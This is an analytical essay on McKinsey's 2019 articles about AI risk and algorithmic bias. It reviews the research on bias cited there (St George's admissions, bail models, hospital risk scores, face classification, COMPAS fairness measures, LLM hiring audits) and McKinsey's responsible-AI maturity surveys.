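# McKinsey's writing on AI bias, risk and responsible AI

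## The two 2019 articles and what they counted as AI risk

In 2019 the American management consulting firm McKinsey & Company published two articles, from different parts of the firm, on what can go wrong with artificial intelligence (AI). The April article told executives how to find and control AI risks inside their companies. The June article reviewed research on bias in the decisions that people and machines make. McKinsey has returned to both subjects since, but these two articles show what it considered the risks of AI to be at the time.

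### Two parts of one firm

The June article came from the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), which the firm set up in 1990 to study business and economics. In promoting McKinsey Global Institute's *A century of plenty*, a book on human progress, McKinsey calls MGI its "independent research arm". MGI is independent in a fairly narrow sense. According to Management Consulted's *McKinsey Global Institute*, an explainer from a careers site for consultants, McKinsey's partners pay for MGI's research, and no business or government commissions it. But the people at MGI are still part of McKinsey. Sven Smit, one of the book's authors, has chaired MGI and has also led the firm's strategy and corporate finance practice, a group of consultants who advise clients on that subject.

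The April article, *Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence* (Cheatham, Javanmardian and Samandari, 2019), came from McKinsey's consulting side. It addressed executives who had little experience of AI and, in the authors' view, too much confidence. Some worried only about systems that could "blow up", such as self-driving cars. Others assumed that years of data analysis had already given them the right safeguards, or left the matter to their technical staff. All three authors were senior partners, and Cheatham also led the North American business of QuantumBlack, McKinsey's analytics company. The article ran in McKinsey Quarterly, the firm's business magazine, and the web version includes an invitation, halfway through, to learn more about McKinsey's Analytics Practice.

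Cheatham and colleagues worked for a firm that sells help with the problem they described. That doesn't make their description wrong, but it matters when they give no figure for a claim, such as that the effort needed to control AI risks "dramatically exceeds prevailing norms in most organizations".

McKinsey had written about AI's benefits and risks before 2019. In September 2018 the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) estimated that AI could add $13 trillion a year to world output by 2030, and an MGI briefing that October covered both the economic promise and problems of bias, privacy and security. Both 2019 articles also discuss benefits alongside risks. Cheatham and colleagues quote the $13 trillion estimate before discussing any dangers. MGI's June article, *Tackling bias in artificial intelligence (and in humans)*, makes a partly commercial case for minimising bias. It argues that people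 will not trust biased systems, and that without trust AI will not deliver its benefits to businesses and the economy.

Jake Silberg and James Manyika wrote the June article, which grew out of a symposium hosted by DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit inside the AI developer owned by Google's parent company. When it launched the unit in October 2017, DeepMind (2017) promised to conduct and fund research on the social effects of AI, with advice from Fellows it called "independent thinkers". Manyika, who chaired MGI, was one of them. DeepMind's review of that year (2017) named him alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs. According to the biography in Manyika's *Getting AI Right* (2022), he spent twenty-six years at McKinsey and also held a research fellowship at DeepMind. He later became a senior vice president at Google. The June article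 therefore has closer ties to an AI developer than its MGI label suggests, though its argument rests mostly on published work by outside academics and journalists, which anyone can check.

Silberg and Manyika also wrote for a wider audience of AI practitioners and leaders in business and policy, and their six recommendations reflect that mix. A company can act alone on some of them, such as testing its systems for bias or bringing in outside auditors. Others, such as more money for bias research and a more diverse AI profession, require action from the whole field.

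Businesses call this kind of work *responsible AI*, meaning the policies and practices a company uses to try to keep its AI fair, accurate, secure, explainable and accountable. The term covers only part of the ethics of AI. Simon London introduced a McKinsey podcast on the wider subject by asking whether it is ethical to use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, how AI might serve pressing social needs, and how companies can deploy it with "fairness, transparency, and safety". Responsible AI addresses the last of these questions. Cheatham and colleagues call for a serious debate about where to limit the use of AI, but only in their closing paragraph, and they propose no limits.

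### Thirteen things at risk

Cheatham and colleagues sort the possible harms by who would suffer them.

| Who suffers | What is at risk |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Physical safety; privacy and reputation; digital safety; financial health; equity and fair treatment |
| Organisations | Financial performance; nonfinancial performance; legal and compliance; reputational integrity |
| Society | National security; economic stability; political stability; infrastructure integrity |

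The thirteen entries are little more than a checklist. The article doesn't define or rank them, or give a likelihood or severity for any. Elsewhere it gives examples for some entries, though not for economic stability. A faulty medical algorithm could lead to deaths, for instance, and an adversary could compromise national security by feeding disinformation to a military AI system.

The middle row shows that the list was written for business. Most accounts of AI harm treat the company as the cause, but this row also treats it as a victim, because the harm it does to others comes back to it as lost revenue, regulatory backlash, criminal investigation or public distrust. At the end of the web version, McKinsey tells Quarterly readers that good risk management can save the company from "a potential existential crisis that could bring the organization to its knees". This appeal to self-interest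 is a sensible way to get an executive's attention, and it probably works well where a harm is visible and easy to trace. But it gives a company much less reason to act where the damage is spread thinly over many people or can't be traced to the company, as with most of the harms in the bottom row.

### Five places where things go wrong

To show where the harms arise, Cheatham and colleagues describe five "pain points". They call three of these, data, technology and security, the enablers of AI. The other two, the models and the interaction between models and people, belong to the operation of the AI itself.

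Data was one source of risk, because companies were taking in more and more unstructured material, such as free text, from the web, phones and sensors. Sensitive details in this material are easy to miss. The article's example is a medical record with the patient's name removed from one section but left in the doctor's notes. A company that feeds the record to an AI system uses or reveals personal information it believed was anonymous, and may unknowingly break privacy law in Europe or California.

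*Technology.* A model can fail because something around it fails. At one major financial institution, the compliance software missed trading problems because the data feeds no longer included all customer trades. This is the only example under the five headings that the authors clearly present as an event at a particular firm, but they do not name the firm or mention whether the software used AI. The example fits their framework because they hold that the same risks apply to all advanced analytics, but it is evidence about fragile data pipelines and hardly about AI.

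*Security.* Companies collect marketing, health and financial data for their AI systems, and much of it looks harmless item by item. Fraudsters who obtain enough of it can combine it into false identities, even when a company is very good at guarding the information that directly identifies its customers.

The article's "models misbehaving" category covers biased results, instability, and decisions that leave people with no way to respond, as when a lender's model refuses a loan and the applicant cannot find out what would change the answer. Its example of bias is a model that combines zip codes with income data to target offers. Where ethnic groups live in different neighbourhoods, a zip code carries information about ethnicity, so the model can treat the groups differently even if nobody intended it or gave the model a field for ethnicity.

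*Interaction.* The person in charge of a machine may not notice that it needs overruling, or may notice too late. The article gives the example of self-driving cars, where the operator's attention easily drifts. People may also overrule a system that was right. A disgruntled employee or an outside attacker may corrupt an algorithm on purpose.

The five headings overlap a good deal. In another example from Cheatham and colleagues, a sales team happens to be better at selling to some kinds of customer than to others. Its sales records reflect this, and an AI sales tool trained on those records then steers the team away from everyone else. Cheatham and colleagues file this under interaction because the staff's behaviour started it. But that behaviour also skewed the data and produced a biased model, so the example would fit just as well under two other headings. It seems best to read the five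 as places to inspect rather than as exclusive categories.

The article proposes *controls* for these risks, a risk-management term for rules, checks or tools that make a harm less likely or less severe. It gives examples for each stage of a model's life. Before building a system, a company can write a charter that states what the system is for and how risky that use is. It can measure data quality when handling the data, and review the model for fairness during development. It can test the system with users as it goes into service, and afterwards record errors, near misses and cases where staff overrode it. The article uses two unnamed banks as worked examples.

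Many of these controls assume that a company can see inside its model and change it. This is true of a *developer*, which trains its own model, but much less true of a pure *deployer*, which uses a system that someone else trained. Cheatham and colleagues recognised part of this problem when they warned that software vendors add AI features to products "often with little fanfare". A company that believes it has bought no AI may therefore be running some anyway, along with weaknesses that hackers might exploit. Such a company cannot review the model's training data and may not even know that the model exists.

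### What the April article leaves out

Cheatham and colleagues cover only "first-order consequences", meaning harms that come directly from developing AI systems, from misapplying them (by accident or on purpose), or from mishandling the data that go in. They explicitly exclude job losses from automation and what they call second-order effects. Their example of a second-order effect is the decline of human skills, such as doctors' ability to diagnose, as people rely more on AI.

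These exclusions are reasonable limits for an article, but the second is awkward. The article's account of interaction depends on people who recognise when a machine is wrong and step in. If doctors gradually lose the ability to diagnose, they also lose the ability to catch a bad diagnosis, and a control that worked in the first year may not work in the tenth. The article therefore leaves out one cause of a risk that it counts. Excluding job losses is also odd, though less so, because economic stability is among the thirteen things at risk and mass unemployment is the most obvious threat to it.

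Cheatham and colleagues write that the consequences "not yet known or experienced" are more worrying than the familiar ones. Yet their main tool for finding risks is a meeting where managers from across a company identify and rank bad scenarios. This helps with dangers that someone in the room can imagine, and a mixed group will imagine more of them than a narrow one. They admit that much remains to be learned about "managing the unimaginable".

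### Bias in the June article

In the April list, bias is one of thirteen entries, and the company's task is to find and remove it. In the McKinsey Global Institute article, Silberg and Manyika instead ask whether AI's decisions will be less biased than human ones or will make matters worse. Any bias would count against using an AI if the standard were a system without fault, but a biased system may still be an improvement on the people who would otherwise decide. They therefore argue that an organisation that finds bias in an algorithm trained on its own past decisions should ask how its people need to change, rather than simply drop the algorithm. The article also reviews studies of whether machines do in fact decide more fairly than people.

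Silberg and Manyika use "bias" to mean *unfair bias*, which is systematic discrimination against people or groups through the inappropriate use of certain traits. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it tends to miss the true value in one direction. A model can be unfairly biased without being statistically biased, as one of the article's examples helps to show. Suppose a mortgage model predicts that older borrowers will default more often, and reduces lending by age. The prediction may be perfectly accurate, but society and the courts may still treat the practice as illegal age discrimination. Data cannot settle which uses of a trait are inappropriate, so that judgment has to come from law and ethics.

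Silberg and Manyika also caution that an unbiased system is not necessarily fair. They point out that statistical measures cannot capture the social setting in which an organisation uses a system, or problems in data collection. A system might pass every test for unequal treatment and still make decisions that nobody should hand to a machine. Someone also has to decide when a system's bias is low enough for release, and Silberg and Manyika hold that "no optimization algorithm can resolve such questions".

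## The research on bias in human and machine decisions

Silberg and Manyika argue that algorithms can decide more fairly than people but can also repeat people's unfairness on a much larger scale. McKinsey presents the article as an overview of where algorithms can reduce disparities caused by human bias, and where people must watch for biases that become "baked in and scaled by AI systems". Both claims can be true, since one algorithm may help where another does harm. But the claim that AI might help or might hurt is hard to refute, so most of the article's value lies in the research behind it.

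### A medical school automates its own bias

The article opens with St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found guilty in 1988 of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that a member of staff had written a program to choose which applicants to interview, hoping to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors. By 1979, after some adjustment, the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

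The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. It then gave women and applicants from racial minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have missed out on an interview for this reason. The program had copied the panel's bias and, as Lowry and Macpherson stressed, added no new bias.

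Silberg and Manyika add that St George's nonetheless admitted a larger share of non-European students than most London medical schools. At St George's 12% of students had non-European names, against 5% at the Westminster Medical School. This is weak evidence that the program was less biased than the selectors elsewhere, because St George's may have attracted more non-European applicants. Lowry and Macpherson found the figures worrying for the other schools, but warned that a school's share of minority students means little without knowing the share among its applicants, which nobody then recorded.

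*Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* provides better evidence of human bias. It followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, after allowing for their qualifications and some other differences. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the names. This supports the article's point that going back to human selectors would not have solved the problem, though it can't show whether the program did better or worse than the selectors.

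The program had one advantage over a panel: anyone with access could read its rules. Silberg and Manyika similarly argue that people can examine an AI system's decisions in a way that they cannot examine one another's. At St George's this did little good for years, because many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who knew did not report it until two senior lecturers went to the commission in December 1986.

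### Bail, health costs and faces

The article draws on research about bail to support its claim that algorithms can reduce bias. After an arrest, an American judge must decide whether to jail the defendant until trial, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the records of about 758,000 New York City defendants to train and test a model that makes this prediction. The model used the defendant's charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

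Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues got round this partly by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see much the same mix of people because courts assign cases almost at random. The extra people a strict judge jails ought to be the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release. The model was better at picking out the riskiest defendants than the strict judges were. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail, or the share in jail fell by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here means failure to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities.

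These are large effects, but they come from a simulation in which the court follows the model every time.

In October 2019, four months after the June article, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) provided one of the clearest examples supporting the opposite claim. It examined commercial hospital software that picks out patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan worked on both this study and the bail study, so the two claims don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

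Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the care programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help.

The bias arose because the software predicted the cost of a patient's care and treated that as a measure of need, but the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more. A model can therefore predict cost well and still rank a sick Black patient below a healthier White one. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer ranking by swapping healthier White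 patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the gap in health disappeared. The Black share of patients receiving extra help would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is also good evidence of how many people a biased tool can affect, since by industry estimates American health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year. But bias in software can be corrected quickly, faster than most human institutions could change their habits. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the manufacturer confirmed the problem on data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

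Face analysis systems can have a different fault. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify faces as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces (86.2% in one of them), so they built a more balanced set from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist made the final decisions on skin type. The systems' error rates were between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

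A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy, between 87.9% and 93.7%, would have missed this gap. To check whether poor photographs explained it, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African pictures alone, which were of consistently good quality. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. The usual explanation, that the systems had learned from too few darker faces, is plausible, but the study could not confirm it because none of the companies disclosed their training data.

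Silberg and Manyika selected examples from a large literature, rather than setting criteria in advance and looking for every study that met them, as a systematic review would. One sound study is enough to prove that an algorithm can spread bias, and a good one also shows how, but selected cases can't establish how often it happens or whether AI does more good than harm overall. Researchers tend to look where they already suspect a problem, and most companies keep their software closed to outsiders. Silberg and Manyika also asked whether algorithms decide more fairly than people, which these studies don't settle. The face study measures differences between groups of people without comparing the software to human judges, and the disparities in the hospital's scores don't by themselves show whether doctors working without a score would have chosen more fairly.

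### Why fairness measures conflict

People who measure fairness differently can disagree about whether a system is biased, even when the data is complete. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, software from the company Northpointe that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a high-risk score. Northpointe replied that a high-risk score meant the same thing for everyone, since defendants who received one reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

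ProPublica and Northpointe were both right about the numbers, but they used different measures. ProPublica compared *false positive rates*, the share of people without the predicted outcome whom a system wrongly flags. Northpointe defended *predictive parity*, which holds when the people flagged as high-risk reoffend at the same rate in every group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that if groups reoffend at different rates, a tool with predictive parity cannot also have equal error rates across them.

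An invented example illustrates the conflict. Two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
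| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool seems even-handed to a judge, for whom a flag means a 60% risk in either group. But a person in group A who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B. Chouldechova gives the general relation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, and p is the group's reoffending rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. For group A, the formula gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.6, or 40%. For group B, only the first term changes, from 1 to 0.43, and the result falls to 17%. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must also differ, except in cases of little practical use, such as a tool whose flags are never wrong.

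In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. Moving the cut-off for "high risk" does not solve the problem, as Chouldechova found that large gaps remained at the higher cut-off that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

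Someone could instead require equal error rates. If the tool flagged 40% of non-reoffenders in group B as well, and still caught 60% of the reoffenders, it would flag 460 people, only 39% of whom would reoffend. A flag would then be much weaker evidence of reoffending in group B than in group A, and a judge who treated all flags alike would be too harsh on group B.

The better measure depends on what the flag leads to. Chouldechova shows that when a flag leads to a longer sentence, unequal false positive rates result in unequal punishment of people who would not have reoffended. When it leads to help, as in the hospital, sick patients whom the software misses have the most to lose. It also matters what the data count as reoffending. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the 51% and 39% partly reflect that bias, and no formula can correct for it.

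### Technical remedies and the six recommendations

Silberg and Manyika describe three points at which engineers can intervene. The first is before training, when they can change the data, for instance by giving more weight to groups with few examples. Simply deleting the sensitive trait rarely works, as St George's found with a form that never mentioned race. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, make the same point about parole. A defendant's number of past offences may reflect biased policing, so the modeller must either discard nearly all the data or keep biased data.

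Engineers can add a penalty for unequal treatment to a model's training objective. They can also train a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's output, and reward the first model when the guesses are wrong.

After training, companies can adjust a model's decisions without changing the model itself, usually by setting a different cut-off for each group. This is the easiest remedy for a company that bought its model from someone else. It also carries the most legal risk, because the decision depends explicitly on which group a person belongs to.

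All of these methods require someone to choose a fairness measure first, and most also assume that the outcome in the data is the right one to predict. That assumption was wrong for the hospital software, which predicted cost. Even if engineers had made its predictions equally accurate for Black and White patients, sick Black patients would still have gone without help. The remedy was to predict something else, which required knowledge of American health care but very little fairness mathematics.

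The article's six recommendations are broader than these techniques. Silberg and Manyika want leaders to learn where AI is likely to reduce bias and where to worsen it, and to set up ways of testing for and correcting it. They ask organisations to base discussions of human bias on facts and to work out which decisions people and machines should share. They also call for more research on bias, with more data open to researchers, and for a more diverse AI profession.

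The recommendation about human bias is the most original of the six. Silberg and Manyika suggest running an algorithm alongside current human decision-makers and comparing the results, and they ask whether human decisions should have to pass the same fairness tests. It is hard to object to the principle, since a panel that unfairly turns away women does the same harm as a program that does so, and testing only the program gives an organisation a reason to keep the panel. But human decisions are harder to test, because people leave poorer records than software does and one manager may make too few decisions to show a pattern. An organisation that tests its past decisions may also produce evidence that the people it wronged could use against it, a problem for which Silberg and Manyika offer no solution.

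### Language models as recruiters

Researchers have long tested employers for bias by sending them matched job applications that differ only in the name. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies and found that applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the same method to 14 large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, with more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each model.

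An older model in the study, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap. The earlier generation also favoured White applicants, while newer models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants by between 0.37 and 3.01 points. The largest of these gaps are about the size of the human bias that Kline and colleagues measured, but in the opposite direction.

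This only partly fits the June article. Silberg and Manyika mostly describe bias as something that machines absorb from human decisions and from society, and a model that had only absorbed past hiring habits would presumably favour White men. The reversal seems more likely to come from developers' later training, perhaps including efforts to remove that bias, though an audit of decisions can't prove this. The direction of the bias is also unsettled. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test of 22 models across 70 professions that found a preference for women in nearly all of them, but also a study in which ChatGPT picked up the male-oriented language of some job advertisements and repeated it when judging candidates.

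For an employer, whether the bias changes between models may matter more than which group it favors. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. If the bias does change, last year's audit is of little use for judging a tool whose vendor has since replaced the model. The worry about scale also holds up well here, because a small preference in a popular model can affect the same candidate at many employers, while a recruiter's preference affects only that recruiter's applicants.

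The best recent evidence that AI can improve on people comes from a study of job interviews. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment in which a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get a job offer, contrary to professional recruiters' predictions. The jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), so the result may not apply to other kinds of work.

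Unlike the bail simulation, this experiment involved actual hiring decisions. But it mainly tested whether AI gathers better information, and an increase in job offers doesn't show that the offers were fairer. *Do AI Interviews Actually Work?*, a blog post by the recruiting company FactoryFix, reports that applicants noticed less gender discrimination with the AI. That is encouraging, but applicants can't see how recruiters later compare men and women with similar interviews.

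### When people can override the algorithm

In the interview experiment the AI collected information and people decided, but in many courts an algorithm recommends a decision that a judge may reject. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges in bail cases did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random.

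This counts against treating human review as a cure for biased software, and against expecting the gains in the bail simulation to appear in a real court. The judges could presumably see things that the algorithm could not, such as how a defendant behaved in the courtroom, but for nine in ten of them this did not lead to better decisions. The other tenth did at least as well as the algorithm, so identifying those judges would make more sense than abolishing overrides.

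*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 50%. Albright's explanation is that judges can blame the recommendation if someone they release is later arrested for a violent crime.

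## Company cases and executive surveys

Human review is also one of the controls Cheatham and colleagues recommend to companies. They organise their advice under the principles of clarity, breadth and nuance, and illustrate it with two unnamed banks. One, a European bank, wanted to use AI for its call centres, mortgage decisions, customer relationships and treasury management. The other, which they call a global leader, wanted a machine-learning model for customer credit decisions.

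### The two banks

*Clarity* means knowing which risks matter most. The European bank's chief operating officer brought together leaders from business, IT, security and risk management. They considered how AI might worsen the bank's existing risks or create new ones, then ranked the worst scenarios. They had not expected one of the scenarios near the top, in which the bank recommends poor or biased products. This could lose customers money and get the bank fined. They also found which controls the bank lacked.

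*Breadth* means controls that cover the whole company. The European bank wrote principles on how and where machines could help make decisions that affect a customer's finances. In some cases, it also required a loan officer or relationship manager to see a recommendation before the customer did. The employee might know of a recent death in the customer's family and hold back an ill-timed offer. This job is narrower than a bail judge's because the employee is looking for particular facts that the model lacks. The bank would still have to record how its overrides turned out to know whether they helped.

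Everyone with a stake in an AI project at the bank, including its executive sponsor, also had to help prepare a fallback plan in case the model's performance drifted, the incoming data changed unexpectedly or a natural disaster struck. The board's risk committee can see the plan. Such planning looked wise a year later, when the pandemic began. In McKinsey's *Global survey* (2020), the companies earning the most from AI reported more misperforming models during the pandemic than other companies did, especially in marketing and sales.

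The bank's data scientists must log the code, training data and settings of every model they build. The bank applies the same governance to software it buys, such as a fraud model from an outside vendor. This partly solves the problem that deployers cannot see inside a vendor's model, since they can still monitor how well it works.

*Nuance* means matching specific controls to specific risks. The global bank wanted to see how its model reached decisions, so it ruled out the most complex and opaque algorithms. The simpler models predicted less well, which cost the bank money, but staff had more confidence in their decisions, and it became easier to check the data and models for bias.

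Cheatham and colleagues also provide a chart of the risks and controls at each stage of a model's life. A selection from it:

| Stage | Sample risks | Sample controls |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualisation | Potentially unethical uses | A charter for each use, with a risk tier |
| Data management | Incomplete or inaccurate data; unsecured protected data | Data-quality measures; privacy protections |
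| Model development | Unrepresentative data; biased results; instability | Fairness review; testing and validation |
| Implementation | Faulty installation; too little training for staff | User testing; tests of staff skills |
| Use | Cybersecurity threats; slow response to problems; failures between people and machine | Access controls; performance monitoring; records of errors, near misses and overrides |

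The sequence is useful because a mistake is usually easier to fix early. But the chart places the fairness review in model development, and some unfairness starts earlier, when someone chooses what the model should predict, as with the hospital software. The charter would be a better place to catch this, if it included a check that the outcome the model predicts is the one the company cares about.

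The two cases are thin evidence. Cheatham and colleagues do not report how many biased recommendations the European bank made before and after its reforms, or how much accuracy the global bank gave up. The work was still under way, so there may have been no results to report. The cases do show what the controls look like in practice and what trade-offs they involve, which is useful to a manager who has only read a list of principles. But outsiders cannot check the accounts, and Cheatham and colleagues chose which cases to include. Both banks also had long experience of regulation and existing risk departments to build on, while a retailer or a small software company would start with less of both.

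In a later case, McKinsey describes an unnamed global materials manufacturer that uses the simplest and most transparent models it can, because front-line workers will not follow a tool's advice on running dangerous equipment unless they trust the reasoning behind it. The company's AI and analytics work contributed to a 15% rise in earnings. That figure covers the whole programme, so it can't show how much the simple models added or whether more opaque ones would have earned more.

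### Ranking risks by likelihood and cost

The European bank's leaders ranked their scenarios by discussing them. Buehler, Dooley and colleagues (2021), in *Getting to know—and manage—your biggest AI risks*, propose a more exact method. Two of the four authors were lawyers for McKinsey, and the method treats risk largely as legal liability.

A company first sets up a "tech trust team" of legal, risk and technology staff, who join a project when its design begins. The team lists possible harms using a grid of six types of risk and six business contexts. The types are privacy, security, fairness, transparency, safety and performance, and risks from third parties. The contexts are data, model selection and training, deployment, contracts and insurance, law and regulation, and the organisation's culture. If a mining company used a model to keep its machinery up to date, for example, the team would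 note in the cell for safety and contracts that a failure might injure workers and also count as negligence under a contract. The team can also consult public databases of past AI incidents and reward members for finding less obvious risks.

Third-party risk is a useful addition to the 2019 list. Buehler and colleagues want a company to know what standards its suppliers follow, and to test and audit high-stakes inputs itself.

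No company can deal with every item on such a list, so the team needs an order of priority. Buehler and colleagues borrow one from American negligence law, the Hand formula, which bears the name of the judge Learned Hand. A company is liable for failing to take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the loss if it happens. Their example is a maker of self-driving trucks that might hit migrating herds. Without a model to predict where herds will cross, the trucks would have about 20 such accidents a year. Each would cost $100,000 on average, or $4 million if someone died. If a quarter were fatal, the yearly loss would be 5 × $4 million + 15 × $100,000, or $21.5 million. The model would cost about $10 million, so the company should build it.

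The result depends heavily on the guess about deaths. With two fatal accidents a year instead of five, the loss falls to $9.8 million, and the company should do without the model by the same comparison. Counting more than one year of losses would reverse this again. The calculation also assumes that the model would prevent every accident. Someone who wanted to avoid the expense could justify doing so by adjusting one uncertain number, and the change would be hard to disprove.

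Whether mitigation is worth its cost also depends on whose losses the company counts. A court applying the Hand formula counts the victim's injury, but a company may count only what it expects to pay. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2021* (2021), respondents in emerging economies were more likely than others to report that formal assessments had found mitigation more expensive than the consequences of an incident. Those assessments may have counted only the company's own costs.

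Discrimination is harder to put a dollar value on, so Buehler and colleagues use a different legal standard that doesn't require one. A company may be liable if it could have trained a model with similar business value and less discrimination but did not. Under this standard, a company has to build and compare several models, because with only one it cannot know whether a fairer one was available.

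Buehler and colleagues also ask for standard documentation and independent review. They want the documentation because data scientists change jobs so often that the people who trained a model are rarely still there to answer questions when something goes wrong.

### The maturity surveys

*State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports McKinsey's survey of people at about 500 organisations, conducted in December 2025 and January 2026. All respondents had responsibility for, or expertise in, AI governance, risk management or investment. McKinsey used their answers to give each organisation a *maturity score*, which rates how developed its responsible AI practices are on four levels. The average was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier.

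The two averages are not fully comparable. The earlier figure comes from McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, which had more than 750 respondents in 38 countries and rated four areas of practice. The 2026 edition added a fifth, the control of AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves). This addition probably doesn't explain the rise. Only about 30% of organisations reached level three or higher on agents, so including them more likely lowered the average. A different mix of respondents could explain some of the rise. In the earlier survey, India averaged 2.5 and the United States 2.4, compared with 2.0 globally, so a few more respondents from either country could have raised the average.

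The scores are also self-reported, often by people rating a programme they run. Organisations that had made someone clearly accountable for responsible AI averaged 2.6, against 1.8 for those that had not. This gap is weaker evidence for appointing someone than it appears, because the score covers governance, and most people consider clear accountability a large part of governance.

In 2026, respondents worried most about inaccuracy and cybersecurity, which 74% and 72% called highly relevant. The figures in McKinsey's survey the year before were 64% and 60%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025). For nearly every type of risk, more respondents considered it relevant than were doing anything about it. The gap was especially wide for privacy and intellectual property infringement.

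About 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, much the same as the year before. McKinsey also says that confidence in how organisations respond to incidents has fallen, citing the almost 60% of affected organisations that rated their response as satisfactory or worse. This is weak evidence, because 8% of 500 organisations is only about 40, which gives a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points, and because "satisfactory" is an odd answer to count as a lack of confidence.

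### Does the spending pay?

Organisations that spent $25 million or more on responsible AI had higher maturity scores and were far more likely to credit AI with over 5% of their earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT). McKinsey concludes that such spending helps companies keep creating value and does not hold back innovation.

The data show only that spending on safeguards and profiting from AI go together. The spending might well help a company profit, for instance by persuading customers or staff to trust its AI systems. But a company that already earns a lot from AI has more money for safeguards and more systems to safeguard. Good management could also lead to both the spending and the profit. The previous year's report made a more cautious claim, that more investment "may help advance RAI [responsible AI] maturity".

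The earlier survey also asked companies that had already invested about the benefits. The most common were improved efficiency and lower costs (42%), followed by gains in consumer trust (34%) and reputation (29%). Only 22% reported fewer AI incidents, the benefit one would most expect from better controls, perhaps because most companies had few incidents to prevent. But since efficiency ranked first, respondents may have been describing their AI programmes in general rather than their safeguards.

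Changes over time don't give the claim much support either. The average maturity score rose, but the share of organisations reporting an incident stayed at about 8%. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that the share crediting AI with any effect on EBIT also stayed the same, at about 37% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't refute McKinsey, because the benefits might take longer than a year to appear and the two surveys reached different people. A proper test would follow similar companies before and after some of them increased their spending.

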